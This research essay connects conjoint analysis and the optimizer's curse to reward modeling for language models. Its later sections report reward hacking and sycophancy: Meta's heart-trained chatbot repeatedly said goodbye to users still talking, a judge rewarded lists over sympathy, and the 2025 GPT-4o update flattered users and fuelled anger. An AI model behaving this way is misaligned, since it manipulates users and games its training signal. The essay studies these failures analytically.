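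Adding the purchase data mainly changed the brand estimates. After an adjustment for scale, the part-worths of price and styling changed little. If General Motors had relied on the survey alone, it could have chosen poorly which of its brands should sell minivans. In the mineral water study, too, the price effects were more reliable than the brands' positions.

However, most of the gain over the overall shares came from the personal characteristics, and buyers gave their reasons after buying. Someone who chose a brand with a long warranty may have ticked "warranty" because the brand was known for it. A company forecasting next year's sales would not have these answers from future buyers, so its forecasts might improve by less than the table suggests.

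The researchers also chose the held-out buyers at random from the same year, so the model was mostly predicting choices in a market it had already been fitted to. Two brands launched redesigned minivans in April 2004. Fitting the model to purchases before that month and predicting the later ones would have been a harder test, and closer to the decisions a carmaker has to make.

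## Why a model that predicts well can choose badly

Researchers usually test a preference model on options that someone else picked, such as the next task in a survey or the minivans already on sale. A firm designing a new product instead searches thousands of possible designs for the one with the highest predicted demand. Training a language model to score well on a reward model is a similar search over answers. Such searches tend to find options that the preference model overrates, so a model that is accurate on average can still lead to a poor choice.

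### Selecting the luckiest error

Suppose a model scores 100 candidate products. Their true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the product's true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The model is fairly good, since it picks the better of two random candidates 75% of the time.

The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 3.5. True values and errors contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average they also contribute equally to the winner's score, and its expected true value is only about 1.8. An analyst who checked randomly chosen candidates would notice no problem, because the errors average zero across all 100.

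James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives figures for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If their true values are 3 apart, the average overestimate is 0.07, and the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time. With 30 equally good options, the overestimate is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

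Being disappointed is not the same as choosing badly. When the three options are 0.2 apart, the winner disappoints by 0.84 on average and is the wrong choice 58% of the time. But a wrong choice costs only 0.2 or 0.4, so the average loss is less than 0.25. With normal errors, searching more candidates also improves the winner, even as it increases the disappointment:

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value of the best candidate |
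|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

A firm that will launch one of these products anyway should still pick the winner. But it would make a mistake if it relied on the score itself, for example by building a factory that pays off only if the product is worth 3.

Shrinkage corrects the score by moving it towards the average. If true values have mean m and variance V, and errors have variance E, the expected true value of a candidate with score s is

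m + [V / (V + E)] × (s − m)

In the example, V and E are both 1, so the analyst halves each score, and 3.55 becomes 1.77. Shrinking the scores can change the ranking only if some are more reliable than others. A product that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 2, so the second product is the better choice despite its lower score.

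*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that shrinkage removes the bias only if the assumed distribution of true values is right. An analyst can estimate V by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores, but one who thought the error variance was 0.25 instead of 1 would put V at 1.75 and shrink the winner only to 3.1. However, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its version of shrinkage reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. A firm can also get an unbiased estimate by measuring the winner again with new respondents, because the errors in the new measurement did not affect which product it selected.

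The size of the curse also depends on whether candidates share errors. Suppose half of the error variance comes from something that affects all 100 scores equally, such as a general tendency to say yes. This shared error cannot change which candidate wins, so the selection bias falls to about 1.0 and the winner's true value rises to about 2.0. But in conjoint analysis, errors often affect only some products. If a survey overestimates the appeal of white, every white e-reader is overrated and the search will favour them.

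Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the model overrates 1% of candidates by 10 points, on top of its ordinary errors. This hardly affects a standard accuracy test, because the model still picks the better of two random candidates about 74.5% of the time. But a search through 100 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one of these overrated candidates, and one of them will then almost certainly get the highest score. The winner's expected score rises to 7.9, while its expected true value falls to about 0.8. A search through 10 candidates would do better on average, with an expected true value of 1.0.

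If the probability of an error in a reward model's scores falls slowly enough as the error gets larger, as in a power law, searching through more candidates eventually removes the benefit of searching. The top-scoring candidate's score keeps rising, but its expected true value falls back towards that of a random candidate. A developer therefore needs to know about the reward model's largest errors as well as its average accuracy. Experiments that optimize against the model can reveal these errors.

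### Combinations that nobody judged

A model can also choose badly when the option it scores highest is unlike those in the survey. The measured effect of an attribute is an average over the options respondents saw, and it can change when the other attributes change. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, demonstrate this with an experiment in which 1,583 people each chose between two political candidates ten times. The survey drew each attribute at random, so two-thirds of its Republican candidates were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with only 3 of 296 real Republican legislators.

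In the original survey, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's support by only 0.09 percentage points. De la Cuesta and colleagues estimated the effect again for candidates who resembled real members of Congress. Among these candidates, being a woman lowered support for Republicans by 1.98 points and raised support for Democrats by 5.69. These two estimates come from simulated surveys based on a model of the original answers, so they depend on that model being right. When the researchers reweighted the original data directly, the estimates had the same signs but were much less precise.

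If the effect of one attribute depends on the others only in pairs, the gap between the real-world and survey effects is

gap = Σ γ(d) × [P_real(d) − P_survey(d)]

Here d is a level of another attribute, γ(d) is how much that level changes the effect, and the two probabilities are how often the level occurs in reality and in the survey. The gap is zero if the attributes do not interact or if the survey shows a realistic mix of levels. For presidential candidates, gender interacted little with other attributes, so its effect stayed close to the original −2.42 points.

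A search for the best option can produce a much larger gap, because it picks a single combination, which may be very rare in the survey, instead of a realistic mix. Suppose a firm is designing an app with up to ten optional features. Each feature is useful but adds clutter, so an app with k features has a true value of 14k − k². The first feature adds 13 points, the seventh adds 1, and the tenth subtracts 5.

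The firm surveys people about apps in which each feature appears half the time, then fits a model that values an app by adding up the part-worths of its features. The average app has five features, and near that number an extra feature adds about 4 points, so the model gives every feature a part-worth of 4. The model accounts for 78% of the variation in value among the surveyed apps. It also passes a test on held-out apps, because they have the same mix of features.

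The model gives its highest score to the app with all ten features. It predicts a value of 62.5, but the true value is 40, below the survey average of 42.5. An app with seven features would have been worth 49. Only one in 1,024 surveyed apps has all ten features, so the survey contains almost no evidence about the app the firm would build.

The harm is small if a combination's value really is the sum of its attributes' values, or if the search is limited to combinations that respondents judged often. The firm could also add interactions between features to the model, but ten features have 45 pairs, and each needs data. Showing people the ten-feature app alongside a few simpler ones would be an easier way to find the mistake.

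Developers of language models often limit the search by penalizing the trained model for moving too far from the original. With the usual penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score / λ)

where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, explains when this prevents the search from leaving the tested range. If the original model also produced the answers that people compared, the data cover everything the trained model can produce.

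That guarantee requires enough comparisons to learn about rare answers. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in a million responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above the rest. With λ at 1, training makes that answer about 22,000 times as likely, so it appears in 2% of responses. With λ at 0.5, it appears in nearly all of them. Kallus also warns that assuming the wrong relationship between scores and choice probabilities can bias the scores, even if the comparisons cover the right answers.

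### What the wrong model costs in product design

Firms that sell several versions of a product have more options to search through. *Robust Product Line Design* (Bertsimas and Mišić, 2016) used survey data from 330 people, each of whom had compared 16 pairs of laptop bags. The bags had ten attributes and 3,584 possible combinations. The paper looked for the five bags that would earn the most revenue against three competing bags, which meant searching almost 5 quadrillion possible sets. Each set would give customers eight bags to choose from, including the competitors' three, but respondents had compared only two at a time.

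They fitted models that made different assumptions about buyers. The first-choice model has separate part-worths for each respondent and assumes that people always buy the bag with the highest utility. Two latent-class logit models divide people into 3 or 12 groups and allow for random error. Standard measures of fit did not settle how many groups to use, with one favouring 3 and another 12. The table gives the predicted revenue per customer for the best set of bags under each model:

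| Bags chosen using | If the first-choice model is right | If the 3-group model is right | If the 12-group model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice model | $72.82 | $55.74 | $56.39 |
| 3-group model | $40.98 | $65.34 | $61.32 |
| 12-group model | $48.49 | $62.93 | $65.80 |
| All three models | $63.69 | $63.43 | $63.38 |

A firm that used the 3-group model would expect $65.34 per customer but earn 37% less if the first-choice model were right. The two latent-class models differ much less, and choosing the wrong one costs about 4% to 7%. Much of the danger may therefore come from how much random error a model assumes. The first-choice model assumes none, like a logit model with an infinite scale, and held-out survey answers cannot show which scale is right for choices in a shop.

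The last row comes from robust optimization, which picks the set of bags with the highest worst-case revenue across the models. This set earns about $63 under every model. If the firm already knew which model was right, choosing this set would cost it 3% to 13% of its revenue. That loss is reasonable when several models fit the data about equally well, but too large if one of them has already predicted sales accurately.

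Bertsimas and Mišić also measured what happens when the type of model is right but the part-worths are uncertain. They drew new samples of 330 from the respondents, with repeats, and refitted the model 100 times. Revenue in the worst of the 100 refitted models was 6% below the firm's prediction with one group and 23% below with eight. A model with more groups can describe people's tastes in more detail, but each part-worth is estimated from fewer answers, so the search is more likely to choose options that score well because of estimation errors.

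The worst of 100 results exaggerates the typical loss, just as the best of 100 scores exaggerates a product's value. In an earlier study that Bertsimas and Mišić describe, Belloni and co-authors added measurement error to known part-worths and found that revenue was usually 2% to 5% lower than predicted. All these losses are differences between models, not between predictions and sales, so they exclude errors that every model shares. More data reduces uncertainty about part-worths, and in a test with two groups, predicted revenue varied much less with 330 respondents than with 25. More data would not correct a shared error, such as respondents caring less about price in a survey than in a shop.

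### Pooling people who disagree

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, even if the people who judged the answers disagree. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what that score represents, assuming unlimited comparisons, an equal number for every pair of answers, and a model that can give each answer any score.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood makes the predicted and actual win rates of each answer match on average. Leaving aside a small adjustment that keeps the scores finite, the scores satisfy

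Σ P(a beats b) = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

for every answer a, where both sums run over all the other answers b. The right-hand side rises with a's score, so answers with higher average win rates get higher scores. This average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how many rivals each voter places below them. It reflects how often people prefer an answer, but only partly how strongly.

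Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. The information slightly inconveniences them but is very valuable to the rest. Here is a version with invented utilities, in which 80% of users have high incomes:

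| | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the answer with grant information | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Utility of the answer without it | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chance of preferring the answer without it | 73% | Less than 0.01% | 58% |

The reward model scores the answer without grant information 0.34 higher, so a chatbot trained to maximize the score would leave the information out, and average utility would be 0.8 instead of 2.0. The model predicts correctly, since 58% of users do prefer that answer, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only confirm the figure. The developer could avoid the mistake by including each user's income in the reward model's input, so that it could score the answers separately for the two groups.

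Pooling does much less harm when disagreements follow no pattern. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank answers by average utility if each person's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, under mild conditions on that distribution. The grant example violates the same-distribution condition because opinions vary far more about one answer than the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons alone.

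It's debatable whether average utility is the right goal. Comparisons can't show whether 10 units of utility mean the same for two people, since a person who answers more consistently also appears to have stronger preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the grant example, though, there is independent reason to think the information matters more to students who cannot otherwise pay for college.

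Disagreement can also come from mixed instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a data set in which some judges had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers, a reward model trained on both kinds of judgment preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on judgments of harm. But the model trained only on harm was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

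To fix this, they estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one, then rank answers by a score near the bottom of that range. This penalizes answers that some judges would strongly reject. One version ranked the harmful answer higher in only 13% of cases, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary pooled model. The test covered pairs of existing answers, so it does not show what would happen if a language model searched for high-scoring answers.

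### Duplicated answers

In the red-bus problem, duplicating an option distorts the shares that a logit model predicts, and in Orme and Heft's simulation it exaggerated the gain from a second bottle. When people disagree, a duplicate can also change the scores that a model learns. Suppose 70% of judges rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 30% rank them B, C, A. A wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, the average of 30% against A and 100% against C, so A gets the highest score.

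If the data also include an exact copy of C, A still wins 70% of its comparisons, but B's average rises to 77% because it now faces C twice. B gets the highest score, although no judge has changed their mind. Judges who prefer A could reverse this by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, so pooled scores can also give judges a reason to lie.

This would not happen if everyone shared the same logit utilities, since a model with enough data would recover them however many copies there were. Developers can fix exact duplicates by merging their data, but *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) points out that language models rarely produce the same text twice. Near-duplicates are more likely, and merging does not fix those. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a method that weights the answers when fitting the model, which keeps the scores stable if people's preferences change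 only gradually as the text changes. In the example, giving C and its copy half the usual weight each would rank A first again.

### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the result can be in the worst case. They put every person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that people choose between two answers according to the logit formula, with a scale of β. They then divide the highest achievable average utility by the average utility that a method achieves, and call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is lost. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

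D = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

A pooled reward model's distortion is at most D², provided that training can move freely to the answer with the highest score:

| β | Chance of preferring an answer worth 1 to one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for a pooled reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

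The potential loss is small when people choose fairly randomly. Someone with a strong preference is then noticeably more consistent than someone with a weak one, so win rates reflect how strongly people care. When β is high, moderate and strong preferences both produce nearly unanimous choices, so the difference between them disappears from the data.

Dividing the utilities in the grant example by 10 puts them in this range, with β set to 10. The pooled model's choice is then worth 0.08 on average and the better answer 0.20, or 2.5 times as much. If about 32% of users had low incomes, users would prefer each answer half the time, even though the grant information would be worth more than four times as much on average. A developer who saw only these comparisons would have to guess which answer was better.

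Gölz and colleagues show that limiting how far the trained model can move from the original can make the worst case much worse. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers, A, B and C. One person in 1,000 values B at 1 and A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The original model hardly ever produces C, and the limit prevents training from changing that, so the choice is between A and B. On average, people value A about 100 times as much as B.

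But if C appears in the comparison data 2,000 times as often as A or B, B gets a higher score than A. Almost all the evidence about A and B then comes from comparisons with C, which both nearly always lose. B loses slightly less often because one person in 1,000 loves it. The mistake would not matter if C were available, because C has the highest score and is also the best answer.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that does not score answers, avoids this failure. It looks for a mix of answers that people prefer at least half the time to any other mix allowed by the limit on training. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds D, with or without that limit. This guarantee is weak when β is high, because D is then large.

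These worst cases show what can go wrong, but they are poor estimates of ordinary losses. The three-answer example depends on comparison data very different from what the original model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be under a limit when the data match the original model's output, which is also Kallus's condition for avoiding extrapolation. Developers can get closer to that match by collecting comparisons of the original model's own answers. That would not restore the grant information, however, because the pooled model undervalues it even when people compare the two answers directly.

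## Reward models put to the same tests

Researchers can test a reward model in the same order as a survey model. They can first check it on comparisons kept out of the fitting data, then optimize a language model against it and measure the result, and finally release that language model and see how people respond.

### Agreement with held-out judgments

The usual accuracy measure is the hit rate on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them labelled as better.

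Accuracy depends heavily on where the labels come from. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested leading language models of late 2025 as judges on three benchmarks. In RewardBench 2, most of the worse answers have a definite fault, such as a factual error. In HelpSteer3, human annotators decided which answer was better. PPE consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer.

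| Judge | RewardBench 2 | HelpSteer3 | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 93.4% | 77.5% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking version) | 93.1% | 79.9% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0% | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1% | 78.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 82.7% | 72.9% | 62.2% |

Qwen3-8B is 9 points behind Gemini 3 Pro at spotting faulty answers but almost level with it at predicting votes. Gemini 3 Pro also predicts votes worse than its predecessor. About a year of progress has done little to improve vote prediction. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 66.6% for the best reward model and 68.6% for a group of language models judging together.

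Part of the reason is probably that people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The arithmetic used for repeated survey answers puts the highest achievable hit rate between 73% and 84%, although the "errors" here include real differences in taste. The ceiling may be higher for HelpSteer3, which combines several people's judgments, and lower for PPE, whose 16,038 votes came from more than 6,000 people. An accuracy of 70% on votes may therefore be close to the limit for a model that has no information about the voter.

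Scores also depend on the format of the test. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) originally scored models on whether they picked the one good answer among four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% this way, compared with 90.1% when Lai and colleagues tested it on pairs. A judge must rank the good answer above all three bad ones, so if it got each comparison right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would succeed 73% of the time. The best reward model that Malik and colleagues tested scored 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on prompts with a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u".

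Benchmarks can also become less informative as developers tune their models to them. The leading models on the original RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on the new version. Scores on the two versions agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the older test.

### Does accuracy predict the results of training?

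Frick and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a market test, because real people judged the results. They used nine popular reward models to train nine copies of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers paired each reward model's top-rated answer with another of the 16. They then trained one copy on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

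The best copy scored 1,216 on the Arena's scale, compared with 1,178 for the original model. The scale is a logit model in different units, and a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine copies scored slightly lower than the original, including one from the largest reward model (340 billion parameters).

A reward model's accuracy on held-out Arena votes predicted fairly well how much people liked the language model it trained (correlation 0.77). Accuracy on the kinds of prompts each reward model handled less well was a slightly better predictor (0.80), perhaps because training exploits weaknesses. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with how much people liked the trained model. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing language models, a task more like predicting market shares, had almost no correlation with how much people liked the model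 it trained.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. It is also one of the highest correlations among many measures, so it probably overstates how well accuracy would predict results for new reward models. The held-out votes and the final votes came from visitors to the same website, which makes prediction easier than it would be for a different group of users. Some of the researchers had helped develop the two reward models that did best.

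Malik and colleagues compared two ways of using a reward model. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, without any further training. They had 113 reward models pick from 16 answers to each problem in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The reward models' scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

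The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning, which repeatedly scores a language model's answers and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a language model this way. The benchmark could identify poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similar results. Some with high scores did much worse because they were built from a different language model than the one being trained, or were trained on different kinds of prompts. A developer who downloads the top reward model may therefore do worse than one who follows its recipe with their own language model.

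Two studies from 2026 also found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of the results of reinforcement learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model to represent the true quality of answers. Lai and colleagues measured the results with tests of mathematics, science, coding and conversation.

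| Study | Reward models | How they were used | Measure of success | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 answers | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Votes by Arena visitors | 0.77 |
| Lai and colleagues | At least 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model's score | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

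The correlations are not directly comparable. Malik and colleagues included many weak reward models, and predicting that a bad model will do worse than a good one is easier than ranking several good ones. Frick and colleagues chose strong models, which makes their result more impressive. But the pattern also fits how each method searches. Best-of-16 sampling can only return an answer that the original language model wrote, while reinforcement learning can move step by step towards answers that were very rare at first, on which nobody has tested the reward model.

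More specialized benchmarks may help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate much more strongly than other benchmarks' scores with the results of both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counselling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, but RewardBench 2 did almost as well, at 0.63. Those results measured how closely the chosen replies resembled a counsellor's, not whether they would help a client.

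### Rising scores and falling quality

The classic experiment on over-optimization is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. They fitted smaller reward models to its judgments, then optimized a language model's outputs against the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the fitted models were bigger or had more judgments to learn from, more optimization was possible before the large model's score fell.

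Later work that used more realistic measures of quality found the same problem. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose among up to 32 answers to problems with checkable solutions. On a set of coding problems, many reward models chose worse answers when they had more to choose from. Some could barely tell good code from bad. One preferred the correct program in only 44% of pairs, so having more programs gave it more chances to pick a wrong one.

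Lai and colleagues found that two judges with nearly the same accuracy can have opposite effects on a model trained with them. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2% on the three benchmarks, and RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. The researchers trained the same language model with each judge. Its reward rose steadily both times, but its performance on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

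Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' reasons. Both judges explain their decisions, and an explanation can be wrong even when the decision is right. In one example, a judge compares two replies to someone who froze during a presentation. It correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but only because that reply has a bulleted list. A language model trained to score well with that judge would learn to write more lists rather than to be more sympathetic. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct decisions, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

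The share of decisions that were right for sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the results of training. This is promising, but the correlations come from only a few reward models, so one collapse in training can strongly affect them. The researchers also used Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference explanations and to check other explanations against them, so its near-perfect marks for reasoning mean little.

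They also tested the idea by training judges to give sound reasons. A language model averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks before training, 59.4 after training with a judge rewarded only for correct decisions, and 61.7 after training with their 14-billion-parameter judge. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the two judges had the same starting model and training data.

Shang and colleagues explain another reason why accuracy is a poor guide. Some errors in a reward model do no harm, and a few even help. In a simplified model of training, the growth in an answer's score inside the language model (its logit) is

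growth = probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the probability of the best answer grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and that of the mediocre answer at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284. The mediocre answer gains probability almost 18 times as fast, and the language model can then keep favouring that answer for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of −1 would speed up learning, even though an accuracy test would count this as an error.

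Errors about answers with below-average scores usually do little harm, because training makes those answers less likely anyway. Shang and colleagues therefore devised an accuracy measure that ignores many such errors. It usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were still below 0.4.

A similar effect appeared outside preference models. When a language model had to follow two instructions at once, rewarding it for following either one sometimes taught it only the easier one. Rewarding it only for following both could teach it both, if it sometimes followed both by chance at the start.

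Newer work therefore supports the 2022 finding that optimization can go too far, but a reward model's accuracy no longer seems to reliably predict when it will. Larger reward models still seem to help. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Training with the smallest tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while training with the largest kept answer length much more stable and gave the best results in a test of conversation.

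### Users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tested a reward model on live traffic, which is the closest equivalent to checking a survey against sales. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can respond to a message with a heart, but only about one message in 1,000 gets one. The researchers fitted a model to a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart.

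The reward model predicted hearts very well at first. For ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the model's average score on 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts. Its raw predictions would be far too high, because hearts made up 10% of the data used to fit it, a hundred times their real share. But Meta only needed to know which version would get more hearts.

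The researchers then used the model as one of three training objectives, alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on at least a million prompts per version:

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages (95% confidence interval 19 to 37). The interval treats each prompt as independent, but one person may send many, so the real uncertainty is larger.

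In the chatbot's fitting data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. After training, the version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still talking. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Farewells and the natural end of a conversation occur together in the data, as high storage and high prices do in shops, a problem that a conjoint analyst would recognize. An experiment would add farewells to some messages at random to test whether people like the farewell itself. Without one, the model could predict hearts accurately for ordinary chatbots but still reward the wrong behaviour.

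According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes another part of that explanation, where OpenAI suggests that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together.

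*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that before the launch, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because of favourable results from A/B tests, in which some users try the new version and others keep the old one. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

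The company gave this explanation after the event, without publishing figures or isolating the effect of the ratings. But as in Meta's experiment, users responded well to the new version in a live test, so the problem was not a failure to predict their immediate reactions. A reward model can pass that test and still train a chatbot that its developer does not want to keep.

Usage records could also help test whether the language models people prefer on Chatbot Arena are the ones they use more. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, records how much text each one processes. *State of AI* (2026) uses its data to track the shares of open models, which anyone can download and run. *The ATOM Report* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's two main models had up to 75.6% of usage on OpenRouter in June 2025 and 31.1% in January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero between January and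 August 2025.

Such figures would be hard to use as a benchmark for the same reasons that sales are. Price, speed and the arrival of competitors affect usage, and many people use a model through its developer's own app instead. Heavy users also count for more in usage figures than in a public ranking. A fairer test would follow the method proposed for Hewlett-Packard's products and compare two models released at about the same time, at similar prices and on the same service.

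### How the question changes the judgment

Tests of reward models usually treat the human judgments as given. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed experimentally that the way researchers ask for judgments can change them. Participants learned a simple computer game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths.

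People can reasonably compare paths in at least two ways. Suppose the destination is seven moves away. On one path, the vehicle makes three moves away from the destination but collects a coin, for a total of −2 points. On the other, it makes three moves towards the destination, for −3 points. Someone who counts points earned so far prefers the first path. Someone who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the second, because it leaves the vehicle four moves from the destination instead of ten, so the vehicle can finish with 43 points instead of 38.

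A reward model fitted on the wrong assumption about which comparison people are making can learn the wrong rewards. The researchers therefore tried to move people towards one comparison or the other, without changing the points in the game:

| Change to the procedure | People per group | More judgments based on points so far? | More judgments based on decision quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number for each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
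| Teaching people how to make the comparison | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

In the last experiment, the control group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" The others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage one kind of comparison significantly increased another kind instead. Developers therefore cannot assume that a new wording will have the intended effect.

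Making people's judgments fit the assumed model usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. People taught to count points followed the instruction closely, yet the rewards learned from their answers produced worse behaviour than the rewards learned from the control group's answers. The samples were small, and the statistical tests compared individual judgments, although each person gave up to 50. There is fairly strong evidence that showing numbers or teaching a rule can change judgments, but the evidence about wording is weak.

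The different comparisons are mostly the same when people judge a single chatbot answer. The differences matter more when people judge part of a long task, such as the first ten steps of an AI agent's work. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) adds that people's judgments then depend on how capable they think the agent is. A short road along a cliff is better than a long safe one for an expert driver, but not for a driver who is likely to make a mistake. In the study, changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities changed their preferences.

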